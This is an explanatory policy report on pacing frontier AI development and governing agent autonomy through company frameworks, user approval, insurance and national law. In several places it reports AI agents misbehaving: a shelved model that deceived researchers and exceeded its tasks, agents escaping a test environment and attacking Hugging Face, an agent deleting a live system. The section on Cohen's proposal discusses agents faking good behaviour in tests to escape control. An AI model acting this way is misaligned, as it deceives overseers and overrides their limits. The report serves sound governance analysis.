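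Waiting after every new model has a larger effect. Lifland and his colleagues expect that if Anthropic kept its 14-day wait while AI gradually took over AI research, full automation of that research would be delayed by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. A 60-day wait, the shortest that Amodei proposes for a law, would delay it by 126 days. Each wait would slow researchers only a little because the previous model is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hopes for.

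Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the driver to stop. He had taken Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but after reading about the 14 days, he thought 85 km/h was more accurate.

These estimates all rely on one group's model of a process that nobody has yet observed from start to finish. They also measure only delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its next model much harder to steal, the pause could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without it.

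### The model OpenAI did not release

OpenAI had already built GPT-6.1 Astra when it cancelled the model's release in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. In internal tests, however, it disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks, faults that matter more in a model that people intend to leave unsupervised.

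OpenAI gave up a product it had planned to launch in October. But its customers already had recent alternatives, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before the cancellation. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The cancellation kept an unreliable agent from the public, and customers waited only about a month longer than planned for an improved model. The November release does not show whether OpenAI fixed the faults or became more willing to tolerate them, although the company wrote that month that stricter requirements were slowing its releases.

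### What the companies' own rules require

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each published a safety framework, a set of rules for what the company will do when its models reach certain capabilities. The table compares OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from early 2026.

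| Company | Trigger most relevant to autonomy | Required response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High": a model helps each researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would. "Critical": it can fully automate AI research | For High, tighter security. For Critical, a halt to development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group; the board can reverse their decision |
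| Google DeepMind | A model speeds up AI development substantially, or can do all the work of a team of AI researchers | Tighter security, and a reasoned case that the risk is acceptable before deployment | Internal governance bodies |
| Anthropic | Leaders judge that the risk of catastrophe is significant and that Anthropic is ahead | Delay until there is a strong argument that the risk is contained, or until the lead is gone | Company leaders, under board oversight |

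These triggers depend mainly on what a model can do, not on how much freedom the company gives it. OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as a research subject but sets no threshold for it. A company could therefore let an agent run unsupervised for a week and still comply with its framework, provided the model stayed below the capability thresholds.

Each framework also takes competitors into account. OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it promises to acknowledge this publicly. Google DeepMind's approach depends partly on whether others adopt similar rules. Anthropic's delay lasts only as long as its lead, so its framework commits it to giving up that lead but not to ending development.

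Even a strict framework might act too late. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, criticises rules that let a company proceed once it has argued convincingly that a model is safe. He compares them to planning to brake only near the edge of a cliff, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought. He adds that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety argument for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so reviewers under pressure would probably approve weak ones. Westover is writing about outside auditors, but a company that reviews its own argument has even more reason to approve it.

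### How several companies could slow down together

A company can reduce its risk by promising to hold back only if its rivals do. For example, it might promise to wait 60 days before using a new model for research if its three closest rivals do the same. Such matching promises could be enough if the developers are in a stag hunt, where each would hold back if the others did, and if each company can check that the others keep their promises. In June 2026, Anthropic called for a verifiable way for developers to slow down or pause together if AI began improving itself faster than society could manage, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*.

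*Coordinated pausing*, an older proposal by Alaga and Schuett, ties a joint pause to test results. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model fails pauses certain research. The other developers are told of the failure and pause related work too. They all study the capability, put precautions in place, and resume only after meeting agreed safety thresholds. The first company to find a problem doesn't fall behind, because its rivals also stop. But every developer has a reason to choose easy tests, because a single failure would halt the others as well.

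Companies could instead agree on a common limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests basing one partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of eight is about as uncertain as someone choosing between eight equally likely next words, so a lower perplexity means better predictions. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Pachocki notes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements made after pretraining.

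Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but prefer other measures, partly because developers could game it. They give the example of a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would predict ordinary text poorly and so could comply with the limit.

A shared waiting period might be simpler. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer send an auditor a digital fingerprint of a model's exact weights, then use the model only for safety tests for a fixed period, at first ten days and later perhaps 90. The auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage. Training would continue during the wait, because pausing it would give developers a reason to submit fewer versions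 for testing and would let improved methods accumulate and produce a larger jump later. The proposal is for a legal requirement, but companies could adopt the same procedure by agreement.

### Does competition law forbid a joint pause?

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but each company may slow AI development on its own. On September 18, 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions less valuable.

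Much of the alleged coordination took place on September 12, when the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and the co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed Amodei's essay within hours. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July statement by employees. The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down alone and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption.

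*Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that US competition-law specialists fear a collective slowdown could count as an illegal agreement. Public approval of an essay is fairly weak evidence of such an agreement, since nobody named a date or a limit. A joint pause with specific terms would be much easier to challenge, and good intentions might not protect it. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work.

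Amodei wants the government to grant a narrow waiver for certain conversations about safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that companies need not wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Altman and Amodei may both be right, because companies can probably exchange safety methods with less risk than they can agree on when to train or release models, which is the kind of agreement that would slow AI down.

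The US government has brought the companies together, but for a different purpose. In late September, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

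### Who gains when a careful company slows down?

If only careful companies slow down, a careless one may build the most powerful agents first. Whether that makes restraint counterproductive depends on how much of their lead the careful companies give up and how others respond.

Suppose a careful company has a 60% chance of building a very powerful agent first, with a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. Otherwise a careless rival builds one first, with a 20% risk. The overall risk is 14%. If the careful company slows down, suppose its own risk falls to 6% but its chance of being first falls to 40%. The overall risk rises slightly, to 14.4%, so the objection is correct in this case. If its chance of being first had fallen only to 55%, the overall risk would have dropped to 12.3%.

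Restraint can also reduce the overall risk if the rival becomes a little more careful. With the chance of being first at 40%, the rival's risk would only have to fall from 20% to about 19%. Supporters of voluntary restraint hope it will influence rivals in this way. Amodei says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He also points out that the White House accord encourages steps similar to Anthropic's use of outside evaluators.

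This is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and a company gives up less by copying a practice than by copying a delay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic encourages others to race to superintelligence as well as to improve safety. Amodei accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, but says it also makes Anthropic's example more influential. He concedes that a company can still set an example from second place, and Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to compete on safety and race to superintelligence at the same time.

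The measures taken so far probably don't test the objection very hard. If the pretraining delay sets Anthropic back only a few days, it can hardly give a rival the lead. Investors did not seem alarmed either. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, though share prices move for many reasons. OpenAI also said in September that it was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped a secure test environment, Fortune reported. Other developers have little to gain from a rival's short pause, but they would have much more to gain from one that lasted a year.

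Slowing the leaders could also slow followers. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on the whole US industry would leave Chinese companies with weaker American models to learn from and fewer advances to steal. If only one company stopped, followers could learn from the next-best American model, which would probably be only a few months behind.

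Short voluntary measures can still prepare companies for longer ones. Lifland considers Anthropic's 14-day wait useful practice, and a government may find it easier to require what a leading company already does. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks there is little time for this. He expects superintelligence perhaps in early 2028 if nobody intervenes, and urges campaigners to seek a pause or drastic slowdown from companies within 6 to 12 months, without waiting for government. Such a pause would have to stop much of the research that Anthropic's six-week delay allows.

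## What can users, employers and insurers refuse?

Developers decide how capable an agent is, but the people who buy it, let it onto their computers or insure against its mistakes can limit what it does. OpenAI's 2023 paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early attempt to assign responsibility for agents, divided the duties among the developer of the model, the company that turns it into a working agent and the user who gives it a task. Users and employers have some power because most agents can do little for them without their passwords, files and money.

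### Five roles for the user

The Hugging Face scale ranks agents by how much of the program the model controls, while Feng and colleagues rank them by how much the user still has to do. Each of their five levels is named after the user's role. The table applies the levels to an agent that a finance manager supervises as it pays a firm's bills.

| Level | User's role | What the payments agent does | What the manager does |
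|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Checks an invoice or fills in a payment when she asks | Plans the work and approves every payment |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts the week's payments and handles those she assigns to it | Edits the plan and can take over any payment |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and makes the payments, and asks her which suppliers can wait | Gives advice and can pause the agent, but cannot take over |
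| 4 | Approver | Works alone unless it is stuck or reaches an action she listed in advance | Answers when it asks |
| 5 | Observer | Makes every payment and solves every problem itself | Reads the log and can shut the agent down |

The name "approver" is slightly misleading, because a Level 4 user does not approve every action. Suppose the firm pays 400 bills a month, 30 of them above $10,000, and a fraudster posing as a supplier sends new bank details for an $8,000 bill. If the manager approves every payment, she might notice the unfamiliar account before the money leaves. If she moves to Level 4 and asks to see only payments above $10,000, she reviews 30 payments a month instead of 400, but this one is not among them. She would have seen it if she had also asked to see changes to bank details, so her protection now depends on predicting what could go wrong. At Level 5 she can find the payment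 in the log and shut the agent down, which prevents further payments but does not recover the $8,000.

Feng and colleagues think Level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. They make an exception for closed environments, where an agent's mistakes cannot affect the outside world, and for work so complex that people would only add errors. They also point out that Levels 4 and 5 can be about equally dangerous. If an agent needs only a quick approval to do something harmful, a careless approver provides little more protection than an observer.

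### A certificate for autonomy

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body issue "autonomy certificates" stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency, a nonprofit such as METR or a company. Each certificate would apply to one combination of model, instructions, tools and working environment. The payments agent's certificate might set Level 4 as its highest level when it runs on a particular model, reads the firm's invoices and pays from one account.

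To get a certificate, the developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent stays at or below the claimed level. The issuer would then run its own private tests. In one suggested test, the agent first attempts tasks without help and counts as Level 5 if it completes enough of them. Otherwise the tester gives approvals, then advice, then more active help until the agent succeeds, and the level depends on how much help it needed. A new tool or environment would invalidate the certificate, though renewal could be quick after a minor change.

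The certificate would accompany the agent's other data, so developers and other agents could read it. Developers could use it to decide which risks to test for and which agents to combine. Others might use it to refuse business. For example, the firm's bank could reject payment orders from any agent certified for Level 5. An insurer could charge more to cover such an agent.

Even with good tests, a certificate would not show whether the agent makes sensible payments or whether the manager reads what she approves. The tests could also cover only some of the situations the agent will meet. The closest existing provider may be the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched publicly in 2025 with $15 million to insure, audit and certify agents (Fortune, 2025). A certifier paid by developers has a reason to be lenient, but one that also insures the agents has less reason, because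 it would pay for some of its own mistakes.

### How carefully do people check?

Most of the evidence on human approval comes from programming. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of the requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate does not prove that users are careless.

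The website Hyrax reports that in a test by Anthropic, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to justify letting software do most of the reviewing, and it benefits when customers leave its agents running for longer. A test by someone else would therefore be useful. Users seem to pay more attention to plans than to single commands, because they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes.

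People outside the software industry also approve many of an agent's actions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 of them supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action allowed these seven 40% of the time. Some of the seven did little harm. For example, nearly nine in ten participants allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But about a third let the agent read their bank transactions, and about a third let it permanently delete an old work file.

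Two other arrangements did no better. In one, an AI model screened the actions first and referred all seven unrequested ones to the participants, who approved 46% of them. In the other, participants wrote their own rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. "Never" rules blocked all 31 unrequested actions they covered, but participants wrote only 16 such rules. All three groups felt they had a lot of control. No real money or files were at stake, so people might be more careful in practice.

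Making an effort to check an agent's work is not always enough either. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) followed 36 people overseeing agents and found that they ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same whether or not people tended to catch the defects in a task.

Poorly designed approval requests make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without explaining what the command would do to the files.

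Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks, largely because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page. Experience also changes how people supervise. The newsletter Resilient Cyber reports that new Claude Code users approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by their 750th session. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, experienced users also interrupt agents more often, though The Decoder describes that increase as small.

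The firm with the payments agent would therefore do better to ask its manager for a few well-informed decisions than for 400 routine ones. She could review the week's payment plan. The bank could also hold any payment to a new account for two days, a safeguard that works even when she is tired.

### Employers that banned an agent

In early 2026, several employers banned OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can control a person's computer and connect to email and other services. The Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun did so in February because of security flaws and incidents that exposed data, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) reports that Meta also banned it, citing privacy and unpredictable behaviour. CloudOne Digital's *Company-Wide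 Security Alert* barred staff from installing or using the agent on any company device or system.

An employer can impose such a ban quickly and without anyone else's agreement. The head of Massive, which sells internet tools, warned his staff about OpenClaw on January 26, before any of them had installed it, according to Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*. But the bans covered one product, and other agents can cause similar trouble. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) describes a security incident at Meta in which an employee followed an agent's advice and gave colleagues access to sensitive data, though Meta found no evidence that anyone had looked at it. At Amazon Web Services, someone gave an agent the wrong permissions, and it deleted and rebuilt a live system, causing a 13-hour outage.

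Employers that want to use agents can put limits in the purchase contract instead. A contract might set a maximum level of autonomy, list the payments that need a signature and require the supplier to keep logs. Suppliers already offer some of these controls. Amazon's service for building agents lets a customer require confirmation before an agent takes an action, or have the agent hand the action back so that a person can change the details first.

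Contracts should also cover updates. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic review the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and its Team plan, while Enterprise customers still have to switch it on. A Team customer can change the setting back, but only if someone notices that it changed. A large buyer could insist that the supplier ask before raising an agent's autonomy, but a small one will usually have to accept the standard terms.

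### Can a website turn agents away?

Amazon tried to keep its store closed to Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity with an assistant that can shop for its user. Amazon told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Perplexity declined to have Comet identify itself in a way that would let Amazon block the assistant, and Amazon sued in November 2025. According to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*, Amazon alleged that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and put customers' privacy at risk. Amazon also complained about having to filter out AI visits before charging advertisers, so safety was only part of its motive.

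In March 2026, a judge granted Amazon a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser. The judge found strong evidence that Comet entered password-protected accounts with the customer's permission but "without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. An appeals court suspended the order within days and overturned it in August. A month later, it rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the agent, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

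The August ruling depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's computers, which send back instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers, so Perplexity had probably not broken the federal anti-hacking law. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stresses that the ruling is narrow. The outcome might differ for an agent that contacts a website directly, and websites can still prohibit agents in their terms of service, limit how fast visitors act or try to detect automated browsing.

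Miller (2026), in *Amazon loss in US Perplexity AI case could rewrite rules*, expects the decision to encourage developers to build agents that run through users' browsers. This would make agents harder to refuse in practice, because a website has to recognise an agent before it can turn it away. Autonomy certificates have the same problem, since an agent that passes for a person will not show one.

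### What insurers exclude

Until recently, ordinary business insurance often covered losses from AI because the policies did not mention it. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts standard American liability policies introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for injury or damage "arising out of" generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) explains that this term includes any system that learns from data and can create text, code or other content, which would include most current agents. One insurer, Berkley, has gone further with what it calls an absolute exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms.

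It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. In July, even one of the people who wrote the standard wording did not know, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) found that cyber insurers have mostly clarified their policies instead of excluding AI. But cyber policies usually pay after a security breach, such as a stolen password. If the payments agent pays a $50,000 bill twice using access the firm gave it, the firm may have to bear the loss because there was no breach.

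A blanket exclusion gives a firm some reason to use agents less, but only if the firm knows about it. Erin Kenneally, whose company sells insurers evidence about AI risks, says many businesses have lost cover without realising it (Hinton 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). A blanket exclusion also applies equally to closely supervised and unsupervised agents.

Insurers could charge different premiums for agents at different levels of autonomy. Suppose a firm would save $40,000 a year by no longer having its finance manager approve an agent's actions, but its insurer would charge $60,000 more to cover an agent at Level 5 than one at Level 3. The firm would then keep her involved. Insurers need records of past losses to set such prices, and they have few. They also worry that one faulty model could cause losses at thousands of customers at once, which is harder to insure than many unrelated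 accidents.

### Harm to people who refused

All these refusals work best when the person refusing controls something the agent needs, such as a work laptop or a bank account. They do little about agents that developers use themselves. OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so no customer could have declined to buy them, no employer's ban would have applied, and Hugging Face could not have protected itself by refusing to use them.

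Ordinary customers have a milder version of this problem. A clinic could ban agents from its own computers and still lose patients' data because its billing company uses one. It could require the billing company to ban them too, but then it might pay more than competing clinics. A large bank or insurer can set terms for thousands of firms at once, which makes its refusal more effective. But if it acts alone, firms that want unsupervised agents can switch to a competitor.

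## What could national law forbid or license?

A government can make rules that bind a developer and its rivals, including rules for agents that a developer uses only in its own laboratory. Customers and employers have no chance to refuse those agents. The rules have to define what they restrict, which is difficult because a scaffold, the software built around a model, can turn the model into an agent.

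Suppose a developer sells a capable model only as a chatbot. A recruitment firm that has never trained a model adds a simple scaffold, connects the chatbot's model to the firm's email and files, and tells it to fill 20 vacancies. The agent spends a week finding candidates, reading applications, rejecting most of them and arranging interviews before anyone at the firm looks at its work.

### Four things a law could measure

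A law could apply to this case because of the compute used in training, the dangerous capabilities testers find, the agent's autonomy, or the work it does.

| Target | Who measures it, and when | The recruitment agent | How a developer could comply in form only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, before and during training | Falls under the law if the model took enough compute, with or without the scaffold | Stop training just below the limit, then let the model compute for longer on each answer |
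| Tested capability | The developer or an outside evaluator, usually before release | Depends on whether testers gave the model tools | Test only the plain chatbot |
| Autonomy | The developer or a certifier before release, and the customer during use | Exceeds any strict limit, because it ran for a week without approval | Add a "continue" button that users press without reading |
| Use | The customer, once the work starts, with checks by a regulator | Falls under the law if hiring is a restricted use | Forbid hiring in the terms of service and never check |

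Compute is the easiest of these to measure. A common estimate is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training) times the number of pieces of text in its training data. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) applies this to Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion pieces of text. The result is about 4 × 10^25 operations, four times the level at which the EU presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities". Developers can make this estimate before training, so a government can intervene before a dangerous model exists.

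But compute is a poor indicator of autonomy. If the recruitment model took 5 × 10^25 operations to train, running it for a week on a chip doing 10^15 operations a second would add only about 0.001% to the total. Compute may work better as a trigger for closer examination, a use that *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* considers.

Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but their results depend on what the model can use during the test. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, distinguishes a system's abilities from its "affordances", the opportunities its environment gives it, such as internet access. It recommends an audit whenever someone proposes to change these affordances. This would cover scaffolds in principle, because the recruitment firm would need an audit before connecting the model to its email. But thousands of firms make such connections, so a regulator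 would probably have to reserve audits for the strongest models or the riskiest connections.

A limit on autonomy addresses the unattended week directly. Its weakness is that people often approve actions they should stop.

Some laws already restrict how AI is used. According to the European Commission, the EU prohibits emotion recognition at work except for medical or safety reasons, such as monitoring whether a pilot is tired. The same software can therefore be legal in a cockpit but illegal in an office. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) suggested restricting both use and autonomy by barring systems above some level of agency from sectors such as energy, finance, health care and the military. A ban limited to those sectors would still allow the recruitment agent, as well as an agent doing AI research inside a laboratory, which many supporters of restraint worry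 about more.

### Forbidding long-term planners

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science*, Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) propose banning "long-term planning agents" that plan far more effectively than people, before anyone builds one. A sufficiently capable agent trained by reinforcement learning has a reason to deceive people or take control from them if they can withhold its reward.

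Safety tests may not reveal whether an agent would try to escape human control. A test that gives the agent a real chance to escape could end in an escape, and an agent that recognises a fake chance can behave well until after its release. Michael Cohen, the paper's lead author, told the Center for AI Policy in 2024 that tricking agents in tests might work for years and then fail with the first agent that saw through the trick. The paper therefore proposes that governments bar developers from building sufficiently capable planners, strictly control the resources needed to build them, and make reporting mandatory.

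Cohen would have the law define these agents as algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to serve a given goal better over a long period. To help regulators tell which of them are capable enough to be dangerous, he suggests listing the capabilities an agent would need to escape control and estimating what compute and training could produce them. He accepts that the ban would catch some harmless systems, because nobody can yet draw the boundary precisely. He would relax the ban once researchers could show that such agents were safe.

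Systems that only imitate people would be exempt, since Cohen does not expect them to use their abilities for radically superhuman ends. He has also designed an agent that works in a sealed room and is built to maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens. It might be able to predict how its advice would affect the world, but it would have no incentive to influence anything outside the room. Cohen admits that such an isolated agent would be inconvenient for many businesses.

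It is unclear whether the ban would cover the recruitment agent's model. Cohen called the chatbots of 2024 an "unholy hybrid" because they learned mainly by imitating text and then received some reinforcement learning. A developer could argue that it had designed an assistant for short tasks and that the customer's scaffold did the long-term planning. Legislators would have to define "long period" and decide whether "designed to" refers to the developer's intention or to what the model can do.

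The incidents of 2026 give some support to Cohen's view of testing, since Anthropic conceded that its pre-release tests had not warned of misalignment this serious. But the company later reproduced much of the behaviour in a rebuilt scenario, so tests can still find some dangerous tendencies in current models.

### Limiting how long an agent can act

Osogami, a researcher at IBM, would regulate the number of actions an agent may take before a person intervenes. He argues that training compute is too narrow a measure because agents now gain much of their reasoning ability while they run. The compute they use while running is also hard to regulate, because several agents can work on a problem in parallel, one agent can reuse another's stored results, and an agent that keeps learning blurs the line between training and running.

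Actions are easier to observe, and developers usually decide which ones an agent can take. They can leave out any that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a weapon. The remaining danger comes from long combinations of individually harmless actions. In the simplest version of Osogami's rule, an agent may take T actions in a row once there is good evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk.

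Testing all possible sequences of actions would be difficult. An agent with 20 possible actions has 400 possible sequences of two actions but about 10 trillion sequences of ten. Testers could only try a sample, and they might miss dangerous sequences that a clever agent would find. A regulator would probably also extend the limit by more than one action at a time, and would then have to judge how similar longer runs are to shorter ones.

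To get approval, a developer would submit a list of permitted actions, the most actions the agent may take in a row without a person, and evidence that shorter runs are safe. For the recruitment agent, the actions might be reading an application, sending an email and booking an interview. If the limit were 200 and each applicant took three actions, the agent would have to stop for a person after 66 applicants. The firm could get around the limit by defining "process all applications" as a single action. Osogami wants the authority to review such definitions. He notes that developers have a reason to choose ones that let their agents do useful work, but this also gives them a reason to count several steps as one action.

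Limiting the actions of groups of agents is even harder. If each of the roughly 1,200 agents in OpenAI's July evaluation had been limited to 100 actions, together they could have taken about 120,000. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents jointly and have the agents report their actions to one another. He has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance, and he acknowledges that technical limits will not stop people who set out to evade them. Legal penalties would be needed to stop those people.

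### A ceiling on agency

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, want to measure agency inside the model. They treat it as separate from intelligence, so that a law could permit a brilliant model with little agency. Their measure has three dimensions:

- Preference rigidity is how consistently a system keeps its preferences from one task to another. The recruitment agent might favour graduates of certain universities whatever the job.
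- Independent operation is how far it proceeds without asking. The agent might guess the salary for a vacancy.
- Goal persistence is how hard it pursues a goal when something gets in the way. If the email system blocked its messages, the agent might look for another way to send them.

Boddy and Joseph would train simple classifiers, called probes, to detect each dimension in the model's internal activity. Software could then adjust that activity up or down. Earlier researchers did something similar with a chatbot's assumptions about its user's age, gender, education and social status. Regulators could use such measurements to set maximum levels for different sectors and an absolute ceiling above which nobody could develop or deploy a system. Insurers could also use them to set prices.

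None of this has been shown to work for agency. The paper proposes a method but reports no experiment with it, and Boddy and Joseph agree that it needs testing across different kinds of agent. Even an accurate probe might miss the effect of a scaffold. If the recruitment firm's software restarted the model after every failure, the whole system would be very persistent even if the model scored low. A customer who had a copy of the model could also turn the control back up.

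It is also unclear what levels would be safe. Boddy and Joseph suggest that an agent running critical infrastructure might need high goal persistence to be reliable. But OpenAI listed excessive persistence among its models' faults in its August report on the Hugging Face attack, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026).

### Compute caps and liability

Aguirre would combine several targets because he thinks each is too crude alone. In Keep The Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, he proposes a hard cap of 10^27 operations on the total compute behind any AI output, and a speed limit of 10^20 operations a second. The cap is 100 times the EU's threshold. Developers would report totals of 10^25 operations or more.

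Below the caps, the rules would depend on how many of his three properties a system has: autonomy, generality and intelligence. If it has two, the developer would have to register the model before training it and get a safety case approved before release. If it has all three, the developer would need approval before training, and the finished system would need an off-switch that nobody can remove.

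Keep The Future Human's *Appendixes* account for scaffolds by defining autonomy to include a system that "can easily be made to perform" complex tasks without much supervision. The recruitment model would therefore count as autonomous even though the developer sold it as a chatbot. But the definition lists GPT-4 as an example of a system without strong autonomy, although hobbyists had put it in a scaffold by 2023. Those early agents often failed, so regulators would have to decide how well a model in a scaffold must perform before it counts as autonomous.

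The compute rules have a similar difficulty. A model's total would include the compute of any larger model that helped to train it, so a developer could not lower the total by using a large model to train a smaller copy. However, the larger model's compute would not count if a person had made a "significant change" to the training data it produced. A developer might pay staff to revise that data and then argue that the exception applies.

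Aguirre expects regulation to take time, so he would change liability first. In the US, people harmed by a product often have to show that someone else was at fault. Under his proposal, developers and operators of systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous would face strict liability, paying for harm even if they were careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Developers could return to ordinary fault-based rules by making a safety case if their systems are weak, narrow or passive, or have strong enough guarantees. For small models, an estimate of compute would be enough.

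Suppose the recruitment agent published applicants' medical records and caused $2 million of harm. Under strict liability, the applicants could claim the full $2 million from the developer without proving that anyone was careless. The developer would then have a reason to prevent customers from running the model unattended, or to charge them for the risk.

This incentive is weakest for the largest disasters. A company worth $10 billion that caused $100 billion of damage could pay at most a tenth of it, and nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Aguirre himself says that liability is not the right way to prevent large-scale harm. He wants courts to have the power to halt dangerous work until licensing takes over.

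### What the EU can enforce

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to investigate them, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* describes. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose.

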